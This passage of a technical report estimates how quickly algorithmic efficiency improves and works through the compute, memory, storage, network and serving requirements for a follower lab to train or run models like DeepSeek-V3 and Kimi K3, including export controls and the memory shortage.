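The weakest part of this estimate is k. To estimate it, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that shared a training recipe but differed in size, and their main analysis had only three, all from Meta. The Llama 2 family alone implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 each year, while Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20. They put the overall range at 1 to 50. When they instead estimated k from every model with a known training compute, the factor dropped to 2.7, though they expect that method to understate progress.

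Unlike the others, the highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls once some model has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes a series of capability levels and, for each one, fits a line through the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a mean with subjective weights was about 60-fold.

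Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth as much compute to train, and scored higher. At that pace, the training compute needed to reach a given score would fall about fortyfold in a year.

But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so the extra compute for each answer offsets some of the saving in training. Alibaba also used its large Qwen3 models to teach its smaller ones, and the smaller model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train its teachers. The catch-up estimate deliberately includes this kind of help, while Ho and colleagues' main analysis leaves out models known to be distilled. Developers may also have trained newer models with the benchmarks in mind, which would make progress look faster than it is.

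The catch-up measure is the right one for a follower that wants to match last year's model, because that follower can learn from stronger models. A follower with no stronger model to learn from should expect slower progress. Neither figure measures how quickly a follower can catch up with a leader that is still improving, because the leader also benefits from better methods.

### Does the catch-up rate rest on a few wasteful models?

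One critic objected that the essay's result depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute. If such a model is the first to reach a level of capability, the next efficient model to match it looks like a breakthrough in training methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, came out about a week after Grok 3 and matched it with much less compute, by outside estimates, but training methods did not improve that much in a week.

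The essay's author reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44. The critic then withdrew the claim that these models drove the result. The critic also forecast a roughly thirteenfold fall over the following year, but expected this measure to overstate real progress.

A more serious problem is that the slopes for individual capability levels ranged from about 2 times to 30,000 times a year, and some rest on only two or three models. The method also selects whichever model seems to have used the least compute, so a single estimate that is much too low can set the trend. The data leave out closed models whose compute is unknown, and some of these may have reached a level earlier and with less compute than the first recorded model. The author's best guess for the next year was 20 times, with an 80% chance of between 2 and 200.

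The top rate also gives implausible results over longer periods. If the compute needed fell 60-fold a year, one H100 could train a V3-level model two years later in less than a month, for about $1,300. The evidence supports a fall of well over threefold a year for followers that can learn from stronger models, but it isn't enough to determine the rate, and a rate measured over a few months shouldn't be extended over several years.

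These estimates all use data from before 2026. Radar Digital reports that the evaluation organisation METR estimates OpenAI's pretraining loss has since been falling four to ten times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025, although measured capability has not sped up to match. The current rate may therefore differ from these estimates.

### Where the 22,000-fold gain came from

A single annual rate implies that better methods are equally useful to everyone. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the saving might be larger for larger training runs, but they had too little data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tested it while investigating which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain.

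Researchers began with a small modern Transformer and replaced its components with older ones, one at a time. They varied the activation function, the way the network encodes word order, the normalisation, the learning-rate schedule and the algorithm that updates the weights. Each time, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

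They then measured the combined effect of the changes, including the move to the Transformer from its main predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Together the changes cut the training compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the benefits overlapped, much as Sengupta found with newer ingredients.

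Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from other research: 2 times for mixtures of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This gives:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

A 76-fold gain is still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure. Either that figure was wrong or some of the methods save far more compute in large models than in small ones.

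To check the second possibility, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, tuning the learning rate for each design. Both designs improved with compute along a smooth curve:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how fast the remaining error falls as compute C grows. It was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer gained more from each increase in compute. Setting the two losses equal shows how its lead grows:

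Transformer's advantage ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Here C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By the fitted curve, the harder target took the LSTM about a hundred times as much compute as the easier one.

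By contrast, the smaller, later changes seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every size. A Transformer with four components set back to their early versions had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's.

Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to Chinchilla's, which recommend smaller models and more text, also becomes more valuable with scale. The switch saves little compute for small models and more for large ones. The team calculated this from published formulas without training any models, and assumed that developers had followed the two recipes.

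Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, they attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 to everything else. The product is about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the team used logarithms to divide the credit:

log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 88%

The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. That gain is smaller than the original estimate of 22,000-fold, and a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. It may reflect better data, many small inventions they didn't test, or an error in either estimate.

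The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments ran for three days on eight old V100 chips. The 2023 figure is tens of thousands of times larger than the biggest run. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total gain would be 485, and if it were 25% larger, the gain would be 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Developers have also spent much more effort learning to scale up Transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

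There is fairly good evidence that the Transformer's lead grows with compute, since the team measured it directly and cites a similar result in speech recognition. The factor of 352 is much less certain.

### What scale dependence means for small followers

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers who train with a lot of compute more than those who train with little. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about twentyfold over a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give. By that estimate, a group training at that scale gained more from better chips than from published research.

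But one H100 could perform 10¹⁶ FLOP in under a minute, and the followers relevant here train models with 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. By the exponents above, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute loses roughly half of the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, but the Transformer still cuts the compute it needs by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The smaller advantage at low compute mainly affects universities and hobbyists.

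Using the LSTM as the baseline also overstates recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers would seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but would show a constant twofold advantage when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A follower that already uses Transformers already has the gain from replacing LSTMs, so it can benefit only from what the leader has found since.

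However, scale dependence probably makes publication more valuable to followers. If a method looks useless in a small experiment and helps only in a large one, a poorly funded lab is unlikely to discover it. A leader that reports success at full scale has already paid for the large experiment. The Transformer gave a modest improvement in the smallest models Gundlach and colleagues trained, compared with its estimated value at the frontier.

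The same effect complicates any estimate of how fast a company's methods are improving. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose mixtures of experts reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers who adopt the method while their runs are small and measure it after the runs have grown will credit the researchers with a fourfold gain, although much of it came from buying more chips.

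Davidson then gives the example of a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the company reports a gain of about 3 times. For a fairer test, it should train a model with the 2026 methods on the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at a fixed budget is 2.5 times.

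He examines whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI research without more chips, and concludes that scale dependence is probably only a small obstacle. He guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, and compute grows too little in that time to distort the result much. Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger effect, but the two findings are compatible because theirs covers eleven years in which training runs grew enormously.

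Followers can use the same correction. In Davidson's example, a lab whose compute isn't growing should expect a gain of about 2.5 times from the leader's new methods, and a lab with a much smaller budget should expect less. His numbers are invented, but companies have the data to replace them with real ones, and he urges them to publish it.

### Experiments take more compute than the final run

A follower has to pay for experiments as well as the final run. In Cottier's terms, if total compute is K times the final run, then:

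largest affordable final run = total compute ÷ K

A lab with 10²⁵ FLOP in total and a K (total compute divided by final-run compute) of 3 can use 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its final run, the size of DeepSeek-V3's. If it needs a K of 10 because its staff are learning as they go, it can use only 10²⁴ FLOP.

Final training runs seem to account for a small part of the leading companies' compute spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the rental price used above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about 1.4% of that quarter's spending, and ten such runs would cost about 14%.

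Besides research, the rest includes serving Claude to customers, which must take a large share, and perhaps larger models than those Anthropic described. You's figure doesn't divide the total among these uses. Still, the comparison shows that a rival that could afford only one 10²⁶ run would have far fewer resources than Anthropic.

Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

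Published research can reduce the compute a follower needs for experiments more than the compute it needs for anything else, though MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

### What export controls have done to the supply of chips

Chinese developers' supply of chips depends on American law as well as money. In October 2022, the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 in AI training but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s.

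The United States banned the H800 as well in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20. The H20 has plenty of memory, which is useful for serving models, but only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H20s at 40% utilisation would have taken more than ten months, compared with 54 days on H800s. The US government restricted the H20 too in April 2025 but eased the restriction that summer. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100, to approved Chinese customers.

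The controls did not prevent DeepSeek from training V3, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and only 2,048 chips, or from later training V4-Pro with about three times as much compute. A rule that limits a country's total chip supply does little to stop one company from using a few thousand chips for two months, particularly if it bought them before the rule changed. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in data centres abroad.

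The shortage probably does more harm to experiments and serving, which need chips all year round. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the ban on advanced chips was. Some Chinese groups now use domestic hardware such as Huawei's Ascend processors, but their engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, which takes time away from work on their models.

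It is harder to say how much larger Chinese training runs would be without the controls. MiniMax and Zhipu AI have far less revenue and investment than Anthropic, so they might have bought few additional chips even in an open market. Alibaba and ByteDance can afford many more, so the controls are more likely to limit training runs at companies like these.

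## Calculations of the storage, memory and bandwidth needed to train and serve a copy

A rival with enough chips for the arithmetic also needs enough memory to hold the model and a network fast enough to keep the chips supplied with data. Anyone can estimate both from a model's published size. DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token) is a convenient example because DeepSeek also described the machines it used.

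In these calculations, a byte is eight bits, a gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes and a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes. Network speeds are usually given in bits per second, so a 1 Gbit/s line carries 0.125 GB per second.

### Memory for training

A model takes up much more memory during training than afterwards. For every parameter, the usual method stores:

- the weight itself, in 16 bits (2 bytes);
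- its gradient, which shows how changing the weight would change the error (2 bytes);
- a more precise copy of the weight, because 16 bits would round away small changes (4 bytes);
- two running averages of past gradients, which the training algorithm Adam uses to decide how far to move the weight (8 bytes).

*ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory, adds these up to 16 bytes per parameter. For a model of V3's size:

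671 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes ≈ 10.7 TB

An H800 chip has 80 GB of memory, so a follower would need 135 of them just to hold these numbers.

DeepSeek used somewhat less memory. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it stored the running averages in 16 bits with no noticeable loss of quality, but kept the gradients in 32. With an 8-bit working copy of the weights, the total is about 13 bytes per parameter, or 8.7 TB. DeepSeek also used the simplest method from *ZeRO*, dividing the running averages and precise weights among chips that would otherwise hold identical copies.

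Training needs more room for activations, the intermediate values that the network keeps from reading the text so that it can calculate the gradients. V3 represents each token as 7,168 numbers at each of 61 layers, and its full batches contained about 63 million tokens. Keeping one such set of numbers per layer, at 2 bytes each, would take:

63 × 10⁶ × 61 × 7,168 × 2 bytes ≈ 55 TB

A real network keeps several sets of activations per layer. Engineers avoid most of this memory use by passing the batch through the network in small pieces. DeepSeek also stored many activations in 8 bits, and discarded others and recalculated them later. Its 2,048 chips had about 164 TB of memory in total. A follower with 150 chips could hold the weights and gradients but would have little memory left for the training computations.

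### Storage for text and checkpoints

Storing the training text is easy by comparison. V3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, too many to number with 2 bytes, so a simple format uses 4:

14.8 × 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 59 TB

The filtered training text fits on two or three large hard drives. Reading it once over the 54 days of pretraining takes about 13 MB per second, which a good home internet connection could carry. OpenAI kept about one-eightieth of the web text it collected for GPT-3, and at that rate a rival would have to start with nearly 5,000 TB of unfiltered text.

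A training run also has to save checkpoints, which are copies of its state that let it resume after a failure. A checkpoint can leave out the gradients and the 16-bit weights, so it takes 12 bytes per parameter, or about 8 TB. Keeping one for each of the 54 days would take 435 TB, seven times as much as the text.

How often to save depends on how often machines fail. If the chips wait w seconds for each save, T seconds pass between saves, and failures come every M seconds on average, then:

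share of time lost ≈ w/T + T/(2M)

Here w/T is the fraction of time spent saving, and T/(2M) is the fraction spent repeating lost work, since a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The loss is smallest when T = √(2wM).

Meta's rate of interruptions with Llama 3 implies about one a day on a cluster of 2,048 chips. If the storage system can write 50 GB per second, saving 8 TB takes 160 seconds. The best interval between saves is then about an hour and a half, and the run loses 6% of its time. If the chips instead copy their data to nearby memory in 5 seconds and the servers write it to disk in the background, the best interval is 16 minutes and the loss is 1%.

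With 100,000 chips, failures would come every half hour, and stopping for 160 seconds at each save would waste about 40% of the time. This simple method is therefore impractical for a frontier run, but a follower with a small cluster can use it.

### Why the chips need a fast network

During pretraining, chips must combine the updates each computes from its share of the text before training can continue. They must also pass activations to one another, because no single chip holds the whole model. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips exchanging updates several times a second.

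For V3, one full set of 16-bit gradients comes to:

671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB, or 10.7 trillion bits

A 1 Gbit/s line takes about three hours (10,700 seconds) to send 1.34 terabytes. DeepSeek's cluster finished a training step roughly every 20 seconds and took about 240,000 steps. If a three-hour transfer followed each step, the run would last more than 80 years.

Combining gradients from many machines takes longer than sending one set. In the common ring method, each of N machines sends:

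data sent = 2 × (N − 1)/N × size of the gradients

This is nearly twice the size when N is large, as *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

A data-centre network sends the gradients faster because each link carries more data and many chips send in parallel. DeepSeek's links between servers each carried 50 GB per second, 400 times as much as the 1 Gbit/s line, so one link could send all the gradients in 27 seconds. DeepSeek also divided the layers into 16 groups and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, so about 1,024 chips shared one copy of the model. If each chip sends only its own part, the exchange takes around 0.03 seconds.

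The traffic between experts is much heavier. V3 sends each token to experts on up to four servers, using 1 byte per number on the way out and 2 on the way back. Over the 58 layers that have experts, the total is:

(1 + 2) bytes × 7,168 × 4 × 58 ≈ 5 MB per token

Calculating the gradients roughly doubles this. For a batch of 63 million tokens, the cluster therefore moves up to 630 TB, nearly 500 times the size of the gradients. Each chip has to send about 15 GB per second throughout the run, close to a third of what its link can carry.

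DeepSeek found that exchanging data between chips would take about as long as the calculations. Its engineers arranged the work so that chips process one piece of a batch while exchanging data for another. They also sent each token to at most four servers and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip for moving data. DeepSeek's published design is useful to rivals, but it still requires a cluster with fast links.

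### Training over the internet

Machines on ordinary internet lines can train together if they exchange data less often. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, adapts an earlier technique for training on many people's phones without collecting their data. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for H steps. The sites then average their changes:

Δ = average over sites of (old weights − new weights)

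A second training algorithm uses Δ to update the shared weights, and every site continues training from the updated weights. The sites communicate only once every H steps, so traffic falls by a factor of H. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, sends different parts of the model at different times to avoid a burst of traffic at the end of each round.

Waiting longer between exchanges lets the copies drift further apart, which makes their average less useful. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested this on eight machines with 100 Mbit/s connections. When the machines synchronised every 100 steps, the chips were busy 36% of the time and the model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 18.7. At every 1,000 steps, the chips were busy 85% of the time, but perplexity rose to 28.2. These were small models, and larger ones may tolerate more drift. *Can Model Merging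 Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) cites evidence that DiLoCo scales predictably with model size and can match ordinary training on the same compute.

Compression cuts the traffic further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, described what was then the largest model trained collaboratively over the internet. In each block of 4,096 changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position:

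(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

The resulting update is 146 times smaller than one containing every change in 32 bits. Participants saved what they didn't send and added most of it to their next update.

The run accepted up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged updates. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so a program tested whether each update reduced the model's error and rejected those that seemed copied or faulty.

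Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds with downloads limited to 500 Mbit/s, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. By the compression figures, one update is about 2 GB, and each participant had to download up to 19 of them. At 500 Mbit/s, that would take up to ten minutes rather than 70 seconds. The reported time fits better if each of a participant's eight chips had its own 500 Mbit/s. If the limit applied to the whole machine, the chips would have been busy only about two-thirds of the time.

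The table compares the main internet-trained models with Llama 2, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023. The compute figures come from the 6ND rule. Lidin and colleagues ran all four base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
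| Psyche Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B (data centre) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 on MMLU with less compute, though it did worse on some other tests and the two models had different training data. The result shows that a model of this size can be trained over slow connections without a severe loss of quality. But V3 took about seven times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 210 times as much. At the pace Lidin and colleagues report, the Covenant-72B run took around 80 days, so the same group would need over 45 years for 10²⁶ FLOP.

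The number of chips is therefore a tighter limit than the internet connection. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, with about 135 chips in total if each had the minimum number.

Memory also limits who can take part. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 TB, which just fits on a server with eight B200s. For a model of V3's size, the same compression would cut the three-hour upload to two and a half minutes, but every site would need about eight such servers, and few volunteers own 64 B200s.

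Distributed training may benefit companies with large data centres more than volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from cloud companies that link their own distant sites. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

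Google has extended DiLoCo to cope with failures on very large clusters. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), groups of chips train separately and keep going when one group breaks down. In a simulation with 150,000 chips, a single group that could drop faulty machines did useful work 88% of the time, and 16 separate groups did so 99% of the time. With 2.4 million chips, these figures fell to 40% and 86%.

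The simulation used a failure rate of one per chip per year. Meta's Llama 3 run had about one unexpected interruption every six chip-years, so the benefit at a given size may be smaller than in the simulation.

### Fitting a copy on one server

A finished model needs only its weights. At 8 bits each, V3's weights take 671 GB, which is too much for a server with eight H800s and 640 GB of memory. Eight of the newer H200s have 1,128 GB, according to *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer. The weights fill 59% of that and leave 457 GB free.

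A mixture of experts saves computation but not memory. Any expert may be needed for the next token, so all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters have to be in memory. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's training computation at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a conventional model with 72 billion parameters. The conventional model's weights need only about a ninth as much memory.

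When a model writes, the usual limit on its speed is how fast the chips can read from memory. For each new token they have to fetch all the active weights, but they do little arithmetic with each. The shortest possible time is:

time per token = data read ÷ memory bandwidth

Each H200 reads 4.8 TB per second, so eight read 38.4 TB. For a single user, V3's active weights come to 37 GB:

37 GB ÷ 38,400 GB per second ≈ 0.001 seconds

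This would allow about 1,000 tokens a second. Real systems are much slower, partly because the chips have to exchange results at every layer.

### How many users a server can carry

The server can read a weight once and use it for many users, which engineers call batching. This works less well with a mixture of experts, because different users' tokens need different experts. V3 picks 8 of 256 specialised experts per layer. If n users' tokens picked at random, the share of experts in use would be:

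1 − (1 − 8/256)ⁿ

At each step, a server reads 3% of the routed experts for one user, 47% for 20 users and over 99% for 200. With 200 users, it therefore reads almost all 671 GB of weights, 18 times as much as for one user, but it produces 200 tokens instead of one.

Each user also needs memory of their own. To write the next token, attention needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, and recalculating them every time would be very slow. The server stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. V3 has 128 attention heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, an ordinary cache would take:

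128 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes × 61 layers ≈ 4 MB per token

DeepSeek's compressed attention stores 512 numbers in place of all those keys and values, plus 64 that record the token's position:

(512 + 64) × 2 bytes × 61 layers ≈ 70 KB per token

V3's cache is 57 times smaller than it would be if every attention head stored its own keys and values. Zhao and colleagues compare it with the cache of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which takes 516 KB per token even though several heads share keys and values to save space. The table shows how many users' caches would fit in the 457 GB of memory that V3's weights leave free.

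| Cache per token | Users with 32,000 tokens each | Users with 128,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 MB (ordinary) | 3 | 0 |
| 516 KB (as in Llama 3.1 405B) | 27 | 6 |
| 70 KB (DeepSeek-V3) | 203 | 50 |

The server also needs some working memory, so the true numbers are lower. With 200 users at 32,000 tokens each, it would read about 1,120 GB at every step, which takes 29 milliseconds. Each user could get at most 34 tokens a second, and the server could produce at most 6,800 in total. A user alone on the server could get nearly 1,000 tokens a second. Batching slows the service for each user but raises total output about sevenfold.

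Rivals can read how DeepSeek's cache compression works, but they can't simply switch it on in a model already trained with an ordinary cache, because the network learns the compression together with its other weights.

### A copy for one user and a service for millions

A private copy is expensive mainly because it sits idle. Suppose a server with eight H200s rents for $20 an hour and its only user generates a million tokens a day. Those tokens cost $480. If 200 users shared the server and each generated tokens constantly at the maximum speed, a million tokens would cost about 80 cents. The rental price is an assumption and no real service runs at the maximum, but sharing would still greatly reduce the cost.

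Someone who wants only a private copy can use slower hardware. Zhao and colleagues report that free software called KTransformers ran the complete V3 on a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer graphics chip, at nearly 20 tokens a second, which is fast enough to read along with. This is possible because only a small number of V3's parameters are active for each token, so the server can keep most weights in cheaper, slower memory. The price predates the 2026 memory shortage.

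The smallest unit of DeepSeek's own service used 32 H800 GPUs to process users' requests and another 320, each holding one expert, to generate the answers. Spreading out the experts leaves more memory for caches and lets each expert process many users' tokens together.

It also makes the network a limit again. Zhao and colleagues calculated the time needed to send 32 tokens to nine experts each and bring back the results, over links of 50 GB per second:

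(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 ÷ (50 × 10⁹) ≈ 121 microseconds

DeepSeek processes two batches alternately, so each layer takes at least twice the time needed to send one batch's data between chips. The model's 61 layers therefore take at least 14.8 milliseconds, which limits each user to 67 tokens per second. With Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips at 900 GB per second, the limit is about 1,200. Zhao and colleagues stress that this figure is purely theoretical, but it suggests that a follower with older networks would struggle to match a leader's speed even with an identical model.

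A popular service may need more chips than the training run. Suppose a million people each generate 20,000 tokens a day, or about 230,000 tokens per second in total. If demand at the busiest hour is three times the average, and each server reaches half of its theoretical 6,800 tokens a second, the service needs about 200 servers, or 1,600 chips, compared with the 2,048 DeepSeek used to train V3. Ten million users would need 16,000 chips, not counting those needed to read their requests. These inputs are invented, but they show how much demand can raise the hardware needed for serving relative to training. In 2022, by contrast, Cottier estimated that even the largest viable deployment would cost only about a fifth as much as development.

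### The same arithmetic for Kimi K3

Open-weight models have grown since V3. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model of this size would take:

2.8 × 10¹² × 16 bytes ≈ 45 TB

That would fill 560 H800s before activations, about four times as many as V3.

For serving, Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in 4 bits each. If all of them used exactly 4 bits, they would take up 1.4 TB, but some parts need more precision, and Hyperstack, a cloud company, measured the download at 1.56 TB. K3 has more than four times as many parameters as V3, but because V3's weights were stored at 8 bits, K3's take up only 2.3 times as much space.

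Even so, K3 is too big for most servers. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular free program for serving models, reports that K3 barely fits on a server with eight B300s and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists 32 H200s for one copy. Sixteen would have enough memory for the weights, but the number needed also depends on the caches and how the software divides the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends at least 64 chips with fast links between them.

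K3's architecture reduces the memory needed for long conversations. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that 69 of the 93 layers use a form of attention with a fixed-size summary, so only the other 24 need a cache that grows with the conversation. Moonshot released fast code for the new attention. An outside programmer then improved it for the H100, and vLLM adapted those improvements for newer chips within a day. Much of the engineering needed to serve K3 was therefore public almost as soon as the model was.

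vLLM also measured K3's speed on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A single user got 118 tokens a second, well below what the chips' memory bandwidth alone would allow. Speculative decoding raised this to 370. In this method, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once, so it reads its weights less often. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, and is larger for code than for creative writing.

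Actual prices also show that sharing a copy among users saves money. Hyperstack ran K3 for $64 an hour at its discounted rate for spare capacity, while Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens. To match Moonshot's price with a rented copy, a customer would have to generate about 1,200 tokens a second without a break. At the 370 tokens a second that vLLM measured on different hardware, a lone user would pay about $48 per million.

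Moonshot also saves money by keeping caches between requests. It says that more than 90% of the input in coding work is text it has already processed, and it charges a tenth of the usual price for that text. To do the same, a rival needs plenty of storage and customers who send related requests.

A follower can train a good model and still lack the compute to serve everyone who wants it. Moonshot's K3 was close to the leading models, but according to genaiassembling's newsletter *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company had to pause new subscriptions after launch because it lacked compute.

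### The memory shortage and what takes years to buy

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. This memory determines how large a model a chip can hold and how fast the chip can generate text. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) attributes shortages across several industries to AI companies' demand for this memory.

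Most of the coming memory supply has already been sold. Han (2026) reported in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that manufacturers had largely finished allocating their 2027 output by August 2026. Most customers got only 60 to 70% of what they had asked for, according to 3DM's *AI吃掉全部产能！三星、海力士、美光2027年内存已提前卖光* (2026), a Chinese account of the same negotiations. By late November, SK Hynix had sold out through 2029 and Micron had sold at least $150 billion of memory in advance, according to Faisal's *AI Ate the Memory Market* (2026), which takes some of these figures from The Wall Street Journal. Faisal adds that buyers are signing five-year contracts and paying billions upfront.

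SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year of the memory shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*), and the company thinks the shortage will last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Sellers have an interest in predicting shortages because such forecasts encourage customers to commit early, but customers have backed these forecasts with their own money.

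The effect on followers probably depends on their size. The manufacturers have favoured cloud and AI companies over makers of phones and computers, so a follower that belongs to a large cloud company may get much of what it needs. A startup can't easily pay for five years of memory in advance, so it will have to rent from companies that did, at the prices they set. Some of those companies, such as Google, also compete with it.

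A rival with money can still get many of the things it needs immediately. Anyone can download K3's weights in three and a half hours on a 1 Gbit/s line and rent a server to run them the same day. Disks for the training text are just as easy to get, and the software is free. Renting a cluster like the one that trained V3 takes longer, because not many suppliers have a few thousand linked chips available in one place.

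Serving tens of millions of people, or training on 100,000 chips, depends on things that take years to build, such as memory factories and data centres with their own power supply. Epoch AI notes that xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis drew 350 megawatts and that xAI planned to expand it to 1,500 megawatts. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, would have needed about 3 megawatts.

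Efficient designs shorten the wait but don't eliminate it. Zhao and colleagues say that language models' demand for memory has been growing more than tenfold a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50% a year. From V3 to K3, demand grew much more slowly than tenfold a year, partly because developers compressed their weights and caches. But developers also tend to use the memory they save for larger models and longer conversations.

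The shortage may eventually turn into a surplus if manufacturers respond to today's prices by building too much capacity, a risk Howell raises. A follower that can wait would then get its memory more cheaply, much as Meta did with computing for OPT-175B.

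## Measurements of how far followers lag

Followers need time to gather data, chips, memory and know-how. The capability lag is the total time between a leader reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it. Most researchers compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, because outsiders can test both and know when each came out. This only approximates a comparison of followers with leaders, because some closed models are behind too and OpenAI has also released open weights. But most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese developers trying to catch up with American companies.

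### How to calculate a lag

Take a follower's model, note its score, and find the earliest leader's model that scored at least as high. Then:

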